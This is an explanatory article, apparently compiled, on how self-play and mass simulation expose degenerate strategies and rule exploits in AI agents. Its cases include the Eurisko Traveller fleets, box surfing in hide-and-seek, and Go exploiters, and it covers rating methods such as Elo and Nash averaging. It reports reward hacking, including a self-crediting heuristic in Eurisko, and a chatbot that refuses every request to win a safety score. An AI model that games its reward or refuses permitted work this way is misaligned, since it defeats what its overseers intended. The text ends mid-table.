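# Using large-scale simulation and self-play to expose degenerate behaviour in AI agents

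## What is degenerate behaviour, and what is self-play?

Degenerate behaviour in an AI agent is behaviour that scores well under the rules or the test while defeating their purpose, or that works only against a narrow set of opponents. An agent that behaves this way can still do extremely well on ordinary tests. To find such behaviour, researchers run very large numbers of simulated matches, often between copies of the same agent, or train opponents specifically to beat it. Researchers developed these methods around board games and video games, and now apply them to language models as well.

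An agent is a program that receives observations and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action for each observation. A match is one complete run of the game. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust the policy to increase the total reward. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so that whatever one wins the other loses. Chess is zero-sum, but a game between two drivers trying not to collide isn't, because both can win.

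### Three kinds of degenerate behaviour

Game designers use the word "degenerate" too. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?*, a newsletter article on game design, cites the card game Magic: The Gathering as the most common example. In its early editions, the rules allowed combinations of cards strong enough to destroy an opponent on the first turn, which left hardly any game to play.

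Degenerate behaviour in AI agents takes three forms. An agent may win by exploiting a flaw in the rules or the simulator. For example, if one stretch of wall in a simulated warehouse is accidentally not solid, a robot learns to deliver every parcel through it. An agent may also beat familiar opponents but lose to an unusual one. A fencing program trained only against rivals who attack at once becomes an excellent counter-attacker, but walks onto the blade of a beginner who stands still with one arm out. Finally, an agent may score well with a trivial solution. If a developer grades a chatbot only on how rarely it gives a harmful answer, a model that refuses every request gets full marks but is useless.

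Two of these forms are kinds of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the score itself is wrong, as with the chatbot, and cases where the score is reasonable but the environment has glitches or omissions, as with the warehouse wall. The remedy is to change what earns reward in the first case and to repair the environment in the second. The boundary is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task. For example, penalising the robot for leaving the corridor would also fix the warehouse problem.

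The fencing program fits neither description. Its score (win the bout) is the right one, and its simulator may be perfect. The problem is the choice of opponents, and a better score or simulator would not have revealed it. To expose it, someone has to test the program against an opponent who stands still.

### How self-play works

In self-play, an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, for training or testing. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) calls the oldest and simplest form naive self-play. It may begin with a policy that plays no better than random. Copies of that policy take every seat in the game and play one match or, more usually, many. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that moves that led to reward become more likely and moves that led to losses become less likely.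 The adjusted policy replaces the old one in every seat, and the cycle repeats.

Many systems also keep past versions of the agent as opponents. Their designers choose which versions to keep and how often the current version plays each one. When OpenAI trained a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, the team played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Playing older versions helps check progress, because a policy that has just learned to beat yesterday's version may no longer be able to beat last month's.

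Self-play is more than half a century old. Hernandez and colleagues trace it to a checkers program in which both sides used and kept updating the same function for judging positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon later reached expert level by self-play and surpassed its author's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, learned from both expert moves and self-play, and its successor no longer used the expert moves.

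Self-play is appealing partly because it needs no records of human games and no existing opponents. It also matches an agent with an opponent of about its own strength throughout training, which helps because an agent learns little from one that is much stronger or weaker. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* made this point with simulated robots that wrestled, kicked balls and guarded goals. The robots received some early reward for actions such as standing up and moving forward, but otherwise only for winning. They learned to tackle, duck, feint and dive without anyone designing exercises for those skills.

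OpenAI also found a weakness of self-play with the same robots. Pairs of agents learned policies tailored to each other, which failed against new opponents with different characteristics. To address this, OpenAI trained each agent against several opponents, some from policies training in parallel and some from earlier in the agent's own training.

Cross-play, which matches agents that were trained separately or built on different models, is the direct check for this kind of fault. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what it can reveal with a cooperative game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers and score a perfect 1.0.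 But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so a pair trained separately will probably have settled on a different one. If one agent from each pair is then matched with the other, they have a one in nine chance of agreeing, for an expected score of about 0.11. They would have done far better with the 0.9 lever, which both could recognise because its value is unique. In the experiment, the self-play agents did fail to coordinate with separately trained partners, and more play with their own training partners would not have revealed the problem.

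### Dominance, best response and equilibrium

Measuring how bad a strategy is, beyond noting that it lost to some opponent, requires some game theory. A strategy is dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the other players do. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant strategy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which two suspects each confess or lie. If both lie, each serves 2 years; if both confess, each serves 7; if only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. Confessing is dominant because it reduces a suspect's sentence from 2 years to 1 if the other lies, and from 8 to 7 if the other confesses. Both suspects therefore confess and serve 7 years each, although they would have served only 2 each if both had lied.

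Most interesting games have no dominant strategy, so the best choice depends on the opponent. The best response to a fixed opponent is the strategy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Outside zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium can be a poor result for every player, as mutual confession is in the prisoner's dilemma.

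Rock-paper-scissors shows how these ideas apply to a contest. A win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so the results form a cycle. Game theorists call such results non-transitive, and they cannot be predicted by ranking the options from best to worst.

Take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player loses half the rounds, draws a quarter and wins a quarter:

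0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.25 points a round.

An opponent who always plays rock would break even against the same player, and one who always plays scissors would lose 0.25 a round, so always playing paper is the best response. If the player instead chooses each throw one third of the time, every possible opponent averages exactly zero and can't gain by switching throws. When both players do this, they are at the game's only Nash equilibrium.

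Exploitability measures the difference. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines it as how much more a best response earns against an agent than the value of the game, which is what it could earn against perfect play. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so the player who favours rock has an exploitability of 0.25 and the even-handed player has an exploitability of zero. Some researchers measure a whole set of strategies together. They calculate how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone, then either add the gains, as Zhang and colleagues do in the first version of their survey, or average them, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Two rock-favouring players facing each other would score 0.5 if the gains are added and 0.25 if they are averaged, so figures from different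 papers may not be directly comparable.

An agent with zero exploitability won't necessarily be the top scorer in a field of weak players. The even-handed player never loses on average, but it never wins on average either, even against an opponent that plays rock every time. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a large game such as Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Researchers can instead look for an opponent that beats the agent, and that opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

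### Why self-play ought to give robust agents

One can reasonably argue that an agent trained by self-play should end up with few weaknesses. Its copies are well placed to find any weakness, since they are as strong as the agent and play it millions of times. Once they find one, the agent loses reward, and training removes the weakness. Wang and colleagues grant that self-play will tend to have already exposed the exploits that are easy to discover, leaving the agent immune to them.

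A theorem supports the informal version. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves and on each turn plays the best response to the whole tally. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this procedure finds the value of any finite two-player zero-sum game. At every stage the tallies give lower and upper bounds on that value, and the bounds converge as play continues.

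Suppose two players both begin with rock, then always play the best response to the tally of the other's past throws, switching to a new throw whenever two are equally good. After one round the tally is all rock, and the best response, paper, earns a full point. The players move to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and keep cycling, but the tally evens out. After fifteen rounds it is 4 rocks, 5 papers and 6 scissors, and the best response to a player who mixed throws in those proportions would earn only 1/15 of a point a round, or about 0.07.

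Brown's procedure requires a best response over the entire game at each step, which is infeasible for large games. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) replaced the exact calculation with learning. The agents play one another and store the games. Reinforcement learning on the stored games yields an approximate best response to the opponent's average strategy, and a second learner imitates the agent's own average behaviour. In small poker games, the average strategies approached a Nash equilibrium. Since an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero, it seems that with enough self-play, no opponent, however strange, should be able to profit.

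The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The guarantee covers two-player zero-sum games and a few other classes of game, which generally do not include negotiations, markets or conversations with users.

It also applies to the average of all the strategies played during training, whereas naive self-play both trains against and keeps the latest version. This difference matters in rock-paper-scissors, where a policy of all rock gives way to all paper, then to all scissors, then to all rock again, and each is as exploitable as the last. Zhang and colleagues warn of this cycling in non-transitive games. It also happens in less artificial settings. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments (2022)* compared training methods in a small simulated world where an adversary picks a hidden goal and must be unpredictable at equilibrium. Under plain self-play,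 the policies cycled and were almost entirely predictable at most points in training.

How much cycling matters in a game like Go is debatable. Wang and colleagues' exploiter beat superhuman Go programs but lost to amateurs. This is hard to reconcile with a view they cite, that real games become more transitive as skill increases, so cycles should affect beginners more than experts.

The quality of the best responses also matters. Heinrich and colleagues assume that the error in each learned response shrinks towards zero as training continues, and that players forget nothing they have seen or done. Training methods that maintain a population of agents have a similar condition. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that one leading method converges to an equilibrium if it computes both the best responses and the equilibria among its agents exactly. A neural network only approximates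 a best response, and if it consistently misses some unusual line of play, it misses it when playing either side.

Finally, the guarantee concerns the limit of unending play. A long-standing conjecture is that the error of fictitious play after *n* rounds is roughly one over the square root of *n*. If that is right, reducing the error tenfold could take a hundred times as many rounds. Later theoretical work covers algorithms closer to those used in practice. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that policy-gradient learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, gets within any chosen distance of equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if a regularising term is added to keep the policy away from extremes. The time required is polynomial in the number of states, which is encouraging for a card game with a small deck but gives very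 little practical assurance for a game with 10^172 positions.

Even if all these conditions held, the theorem would guarantee protection only against opponents. It applies to the game as programmed, including any bugs. For example, if the warehouse wall is not solid in the simulation, perfect play will go through it whenever that helps.

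## What flaws in rules and environments has self-play exposed?

Self-play rewards whatever wins, including legal moves that the game's designers did not anticipate. Over thousands of matches, training will find many such moves and keep the ones that win, so heavy self-play tests the game as well as the players. The best-known early case dates from 1981 and involved a researcher who was only trying to win a tournament.

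### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko to discover useful concepts and rules of thumb in whatever field he described to it. One field was the wargame Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships to fight the other players' fleets. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports about 50 design choices per ship, most with around ten options, and up to 100 ships in a fleet. The tactics were mostly trivial, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

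Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, such as armour, agility and types of weapon. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast, moderately armoured and carrying one enormous gun. This was the conventional wisdom at the time, and the game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that the best possible fleet was about 20 giant ships.

Eurisko then altered the fleet, randomly at first, discarded illegal designs and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. To choose between them, it checked the rules against earlier battles, then built new fleets that obeyed one rule and broke the others. Each successful fleet had beaten the previous one and a few random ancestors, much as modern self-play agents train against their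 own past versions. If the results formed a cycle, Eurisko kept all the candidates at a slightly lower rating and tried something very different.

The ships in the fleets gradually became smaller, more numerous and more heavily armoured. The fleet that Lenat took to the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 giants. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left about 15 giants against 81 of Eurisko's ships. The second left 11 against 70, the fourth left 1 against 46, and the fifth ended the battle. A giant gun usually sank one ship per exchange, however cheap the ship, so the giants ran out first.

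Some of the other ships came from accidents. In one simulated battle, one side's only survivor was a small, very agile lifeboat that nothing could hit, round after round. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of the fleet. It then looked for a design that could destroy one, in case an opponent did the same. The result was an unarmoured ship with the largest possible guidance computer and a single huge accelerator weapon, which was ineffective in most other combat.

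The lifeboat was valuable because the rules also allowed repairs. A losing player could withdraw every other ship, repair them all while the lifeboat held the line, and effectively restart the battle as often as necessary. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered. The rule for crew losses had another loophole. A hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit had no effect.

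The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Among other things, they banned repairs, which made the lifeboat almost worthless. Lenat ran Eurisko again and won again, this time with a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour. He thought the program had found loopholes and lucky interactions between rules that the designers had not foreseen, and did not claim that it had learned anything about naval warfare.

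The search also found a loophole in Eurisko. The program rated its own rules of thumb and recorded which of them had created each new concept. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a rule that did nothing useful but whose rating kept rising because it searched for the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

### How much of the Eurisko story is documented?

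Eurisko won with Lenat's help. He reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, but maintained that neither could have won alone and that the innovative designs were all Eurisko's.

Lenat reports 1,300 hours of processing time, and Johnson, who interviewed him, reports about 10,000 battles. That averages just under eight minutes a battle, within the 2 to 30 minutes that both give. But Lenat's figure probably includes work for the second tournament, while Johnson's refers to the first.

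The claim that Eurisko became the top-ranked player in the United States is less certain. According to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), an enthusiast's notes, there were three national competitions in 1981, with three different winners and no play-off.

Eurisko was not the only entrant to notice that the rules favoured many small, tough ships. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, and the pattern may have been wider still. Doug Housman, who ran tournament games, writes in a draft of new rules, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), that the nuclear missile was the best weapon and that "rocks", ships built from hollowed-out asteroids, had won the first year's tournaments. Eurisko's main ships were of this kind. Hobby Pages, however, calls the other two winning fleets conventional. If people were finding the same weakness without a computer,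 the victory is weaker evidence of Eurisko's ingenuity, though still good evidence of a flaw in the game. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that any program able to simulate enough battles could probably have done what Eurisko did, and proposes testing this with ordinary machine learning.

Much less survives from 1982. A hobby magazine printed the 1981 fleet, but neither Hobby Pages nor Pete, another enthusiast trying to reconstruct the tournaments, had found a listing of the 1982 fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the event. They had been considering changes for much longer, since Housman had already proposed an end to repairs in a draft whose file is dated 4 February 1982. The file is in a directory labelled with what look like Lenat's initials, so he may well have known about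 the planned changes before the announcement.

The most repeated part of the story is that the organisers banned Eurisko. According to Johnson, Lenat said they asked him not to return and told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. No organiser's account confirms this, and Lenat was still looking forward to that year's competition in his 1983 paper, though the request may have come after he wrote it.

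### Hide-and-seek in a physics simulator

Eurisko worked with concepts a person had written for it, but later agents found comparable loopholes with far less help. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents trained by self-play in simulated hide-and-seek. Each match had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

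A match lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if every hider was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million matches, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. Another 75 million matches later, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the shelter walls. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

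The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million matches, the seekers had learned to take a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues called this box surfing. It works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this whether or not the agent is standing on the ground. An agent on top of a box can therefore grab the box and move it along with itself. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

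Ramp climbing and box surfing were both surprising, but only box surfing depends on impossible physics. The agents found other faults of that kind. According to Packt Hub's summary of the project, hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and kept running, away from the arena. A penalty for leaving the play area prevented this. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's own account of the project, says that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

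A short experiment would have missed box surfing. With Baker and colleagues' standard settings, agents needed about 132 million matches and 34 hours of training to reach even the earlier stage where hiders lock the ramps away. Anyone who stopped there would have seen a sensible game of hide-and-seek. Agents trained with much smaller batches never got that far, and fewer strategies emerged when the arena varied less between matches. A simulation that reveals no exploits may have been too small or too uniform.

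The scores would not have revealed the exploit either. Baker and colleagues point out that a new skill does not necessarily change a team's reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. The researchers tracked changes in strategy by recording how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, but box surfing appeared in these records as only a slight increase in box movement. Someone had to watch the seekers to learn what they were doing. Examining only the finished agents would not reveal the flaw, even though it is still in the simulator, because the seekers can no longer surf once the hiders lock all the boxes.

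### Simulated playtesting

Game designers have since adopted simulation deliberately. Balancing a game means adjusting its rules and numbers until it is fair and interesting, and each adjustment usually requires another long round of testing with people. Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (2012), argue that designers need quicker feedback. Their method, restricted play, measures how important part of a game is by limiting what one player may do. Suppose two copies of an agent each win half their matches, and the designer then forbids one copy to use a particular card. If that copy still wins 48% of the time, the card hardly matters, but if it wins only 10%, the game depends on the card far more than the designer probably wanted. The designer can also limit an agent to one type of attack. If it still wins half its matches, the other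 attacks are unnecessary.

The agents need not be very sophisticated. In 2017 Fernando de Mesentier Silva and colleagues used four agents that followed hand-written rules of thumb to study Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim railway routes between cities. *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* (2018) applied the idea to a commercial video game, The Sims Mobile, and built its four test cases around questions from the game's designers. The answers are reliable only if such agents play enough like people, which is a separate problem.

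Stronger agents are useful when a rule is so new that no experts exist. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) uses AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play, to explore alternative rules for chess. One variant removes castling, the move that brings the king to safety behind a rook. Human masters have almost no experience of chess without castling, but a program can learn it through self-play just as it learns standard chess.

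### Telling a flaw from a surprise

An unexpected strategy may exploit a fault in the rules, or it may just be good play. An analyst can investigate by changing the rule that the strategy seems to exploit, training the agents again and checking whether the strategy survives. For box surfing, the obvious change is to let agents propel themselves only when they are touching the ground. Surfing should then disappear, while shelters and ramp climbing should remain, since neither requires an agent to propel itself with nothing to push against.

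The two Traveller tournaments were an unplanned test of this sort. The lifeboat disappeared once repairs were banned, so its value had depended on repairs being allowed. Heavy armour disappeared too. But Lenat reports that the 1982 fleet still had no large weapons, even though the new rules had made them much cheaper, so the case against them evidently did not depend on price. Eurisko's most general discovery, that the best design is usually close to an extreme but not at it, also held under both sets of rules.

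The organisers changed several rules at once, so it is hard to say why armour stopped being an advantage. Changing one rule at a time would make the cause easier to identify. The agents also need to retrain under each version, because old agents may keep using a strategy that no longer works and will not have discovered what the new rule makes possible. Lenat's second victory illustrates the latter risk, since the revised rules closed one set of loopholes and opened another.

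Even a clean result only shows that a strategy depends on a rule. If a chess federation banned castling, it would vanish from every game, but nobody would conclude that castling had been a bug. To call a strategy a flaw, somebody has to say what the rule was for, which the simulator does not record. Lenat wanted to win at Traveller and had no complaint about the loopholes in its rules. Housman wanted to change the rules because some were unrealistic and some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result, which are judgements about what makes a good wargame.

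Automated balancing tools need the same kind of judgement before they can start. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* describes a program that adjusts a game's numbers through repeated simulation, but the designer must first draw a diagram of how well each strategy should do against the others. The designer might want every strategy to have an equal chance, or might want a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In a later study, *Evolving Maps and Decks for Ticket to Ride*, de Mesentier Silva, Lee and colleagues (2018) had a program search for new boards and decks of cards. They told it to look for games with a well-shaped arc and for decks that made the cities about equally desirable. A designer who preferred a few cities worth fighting over would have needed a different target, and would have rejected some of the results that met this one.

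## How do thousands of matches show that a strategy is dominant or exploitable?

Researchers who want to balance a game or test an agent usually begin by playing a population of agents against one another and recording the results in a payoff table. The table has one row and one column per agent, and each cell gives the row agent's average result against the column agent. Researchers can read different parts of the table to tell whether an agent is strong, dominant or exploitable.

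### From a pool of agents to a payoff table

After choosing the pool, the researchers match every agent with every other. A hundred agents make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so at 1,000 games per pair they play 4.95 million games. If one seat has an advantage, as White does in chess, each agent in a pair takes that seat for half their games.

Researchers rarely know the exact payoffs, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out, so they estimate each cell of the payoff table from a sample of games. Near a 50% win rate, the 95% margin of error after *n* games is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 3 percentage points with 1,000 games and about 14 with 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

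Large tables also produce bad match-ups by luck. Suppose 100 agents are equally strong and each pair plays 50 games. An agent's worst result will typically be about 32%, although its true win rate against every opponent is 50%. With 1,000 games a pair, the worst result will be about 46%. A researcher who spots a bad match-up should therefore replay that pair with new games. A severe weakness takes few games to confirm. An opponent with a true win rate of 95% will almost certainly win at least 40 of 50 new games, which an equal opponent would do less than once in 80,000 attempts.

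The agents themselves may vary too. In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to play chess, bridge, Texas hold'em and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. In one tournament, six models each wrote a program in each of four rounds, after studying the previous round's programs and results. In chess, for instance, all 24 programs then played one another. The researchers repeated the matches to reduce the effect of luck, and repeated the whole tournament four times because the models wrote different programs each time. The rankings were relatively stable. Texas hold'em seats many players at one table, so the researchers recorded win rates from group matches instead.

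One agent weakly dominates another if its row in the completed table is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, applied this check to nine strategies written in ordinary English. In each round, one player reads the other's strategy, then either splits an endowment of 60 equally or keeps it all. A language model decides which choice the first player's strategy implies. Sharing only with strategies that appear cooperative weakly dominated always sharing. The selective strategy did better against three of the nine opponents and equally well against the rest. It kept everything when it met a purely selfish strategy, and it received a share from two strategies that refused to share with unconditional givers. None of the nine dominated all the others, and adding a tenth strategy could overturn any of these comparisons.

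### Why averages depend on who is in the pool

When no agent dominates, ranking agents by their average results can leave them tied. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every agent wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three average 50%.

If two exact copies of B are added, A has three opponents it beats 70% of the time and one it beats 30% of the time, so its average rises to 60%. C's average falls to 40%, and B and its copies stay at 50%. A now looks like the best agent and C the worst, though no agent has changed. This can easily happen by accident, for example if the pool includes many saved versions of one agent from late in its training.

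A strategy's success in a tournament can depend on the opponents it meets. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which people submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both programs earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned none. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both tournaments. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It had the highest average score because it scored well by cooperating with many different programs.

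For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the 63 original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner by chance. The field also suited Tit for Tat, because entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many wrote programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies from the research literature, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, at 16th. In the original field, Tit for Tat also lost its lead when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped.

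Still, Tit for Tat usually won when a few strategies were added. Knight and colleagues tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of the new strategies to the original 63, which gave almost 79 million fields. Tit for Tat won 85% of the fields with one newcomer and at least 60% of those with more.

An entrant can also try to shape the field. In 2004, a team from Southampton University won a 20th-anniversary tournament that had 233 entries. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) quotes the objection that the team's approach violated the spirit of the game, which assumes that the prisoners cannot communicate.

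### Elo ratings and hidden cycles

Many leaderboards use Elo ratings rather than plain averages. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes its use in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers. Each player *i* has a single rating r_i, and the predicted probability that *i* beats *j* is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A 400-point Elo lead means a predicted win rate of about 91%. After each game, the player's rating changes by a constant, commonly 16 or 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the prediction.

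*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. Elo therefore ignores which opponents the wins came from. In the cycle of A, B and C, the totals are equal, so the ratings are too, and Elo predicts 50% for every match. When the two extra copies of B are added and every pair plays the same number of games, A settles about 57 points above B, and C about 57 below. Elo then predicts that A will beat C in 66% of their matches, but A wins only 30%.

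Elo can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if, for any three agents, the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first add up to zero. The log-odds of a win rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50% and about 0.85 at 70%. For A, B and C, the log-odds add up to about 2.5, so Elo cannot reproduce their win rates exactly.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among early Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups. Their multidimensional version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cyclic strengths, predicted the right favourite in all three. But this version can also be manipulated by adding copies of agents, according to *Evaluating Agents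 using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

### Nash averaging and alpha-rank

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with copies. Imagine a game played on the payoff table itself. Two people each pick an agent, at random if they wish, and each scores the log-odds of their agent beating the other's. The method finds the mixture of agents that each person uses at this game's Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, it takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture:

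rating of *i* = Σ_j w_j × ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)),

where w_j is the equilibrium weight on agent *j* and p_ij is the probability that *i* beats *j*.

In the original cycle, each agent has a weight of one third. A's rating is 0.85/3 − 0.85/3 = 0, and B and C also have ratings of zero. When the two copies of B join, they share B's third equally with it, so each of the three has a weight of one ninth. Their total weight is still one third, so every rating stays at zero, as it would with any number of copies.

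Nash averaging can also rate agents against tasks: one player chooses an agent, and the other chooses the hardest mixture of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. Several programs had beaten people on average, but under this method the human tied with the best of them. The researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs of the time.

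The equilibrium used in Nash averaging can jump when the win rates change slightly, which is a problem when the table contains sampling error. It also depends entirely on the agents in the table, and users cannot give extra weight to a task they have good reason to care about. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that the final ratings may depend on just a few tasks, wasting most of the data. It instead proposes treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, then combining the rankings.

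Alpha-rank simulates evolution instead of finding an equilibrium. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) explains that the method models populations of individuals that each follow a strategy. Occasionally a mutant with a different strategy appears, and it is more likely to take over if it earns more. These takeovers form a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A strategy's score is the share of time that the process spends on it in the long run. The method works for games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. In the original paper, *α-Rank* (2019), rock, paper and scissors each score 0.33.

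Copies do change alpha-rank's scores, however. Suppose that every rival is equally likely to appear as a mutant, and that it can replace the current strategy only if it wins at least half their matches. With A, B and C alone, the process spends a third of its time on each, so each scores 1/3. With the two extra copies of B, the process leaves C three times as fast, because three mutants can now replace it. A's score rises to 3/7, and C's falls to 1/7.

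### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Copies are a practical problem on language-model leaderboards because anyone can submit the same kind of prompt many times. Nash averaging does not transfer easily to this setting because each comparison involves two models and a prompt, which naturally makes it a three-player game. Such games can have many equilibria with different consequences. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to prefer either.

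In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) set up a game in which one player chooses a prompt and two others each choose a model. The model players try to win the comparison, while the prompt player scores higher when the prompt separates the two models clearly. They selected one equilibrium using a measure of evenness that counts identical choices as one.

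Liu and colleagues tested this on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging the answers. They then added duplicates of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply with 250 added, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500. Its first place means little because it was judging its own answers, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective ranking. The stability of its rank is more informative. That stability is guaranteed only for exact duplicates, but the rankings also stayed fairly stable with near-duplicates.

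Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to select a single equilibrium. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of choices for all the players from a known distribution. No player can expect to gain by rejecting the mediator's advice beforehand and committing to one fixed choice. The deviation rating of a choice *a′* for player *p* is the expected gain from committing to it:

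rating of *a′* = Σ_a σ(*a*) × [G_p(*a′*, others in *a*) − G_p(*a*)],

where σ(*a*) is the probability of combination *a* and G_p is the player's payoff. At equilibrium this is never above zero. The algorithm finds the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the choices that reach that limit, and repeats the process for the rest. The resulting ratings are unique, and copies do not affect them. In a two-player zero-sum game they equal the Nash averages minus a constant, so A, B and C would tie again.

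Marris and colleagues applied the method to 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place. Each had its own strengths, such as code generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the models had been ranked by average score, their order would have depended on how many tasks of each type the benchmark happened to include.

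### Why a good rating can hide a bad match-up

Return to the original three agents and add a fourth, X, which beats A 95% of the time but loses to B and C 95% of the time. The win rates are now:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against X | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
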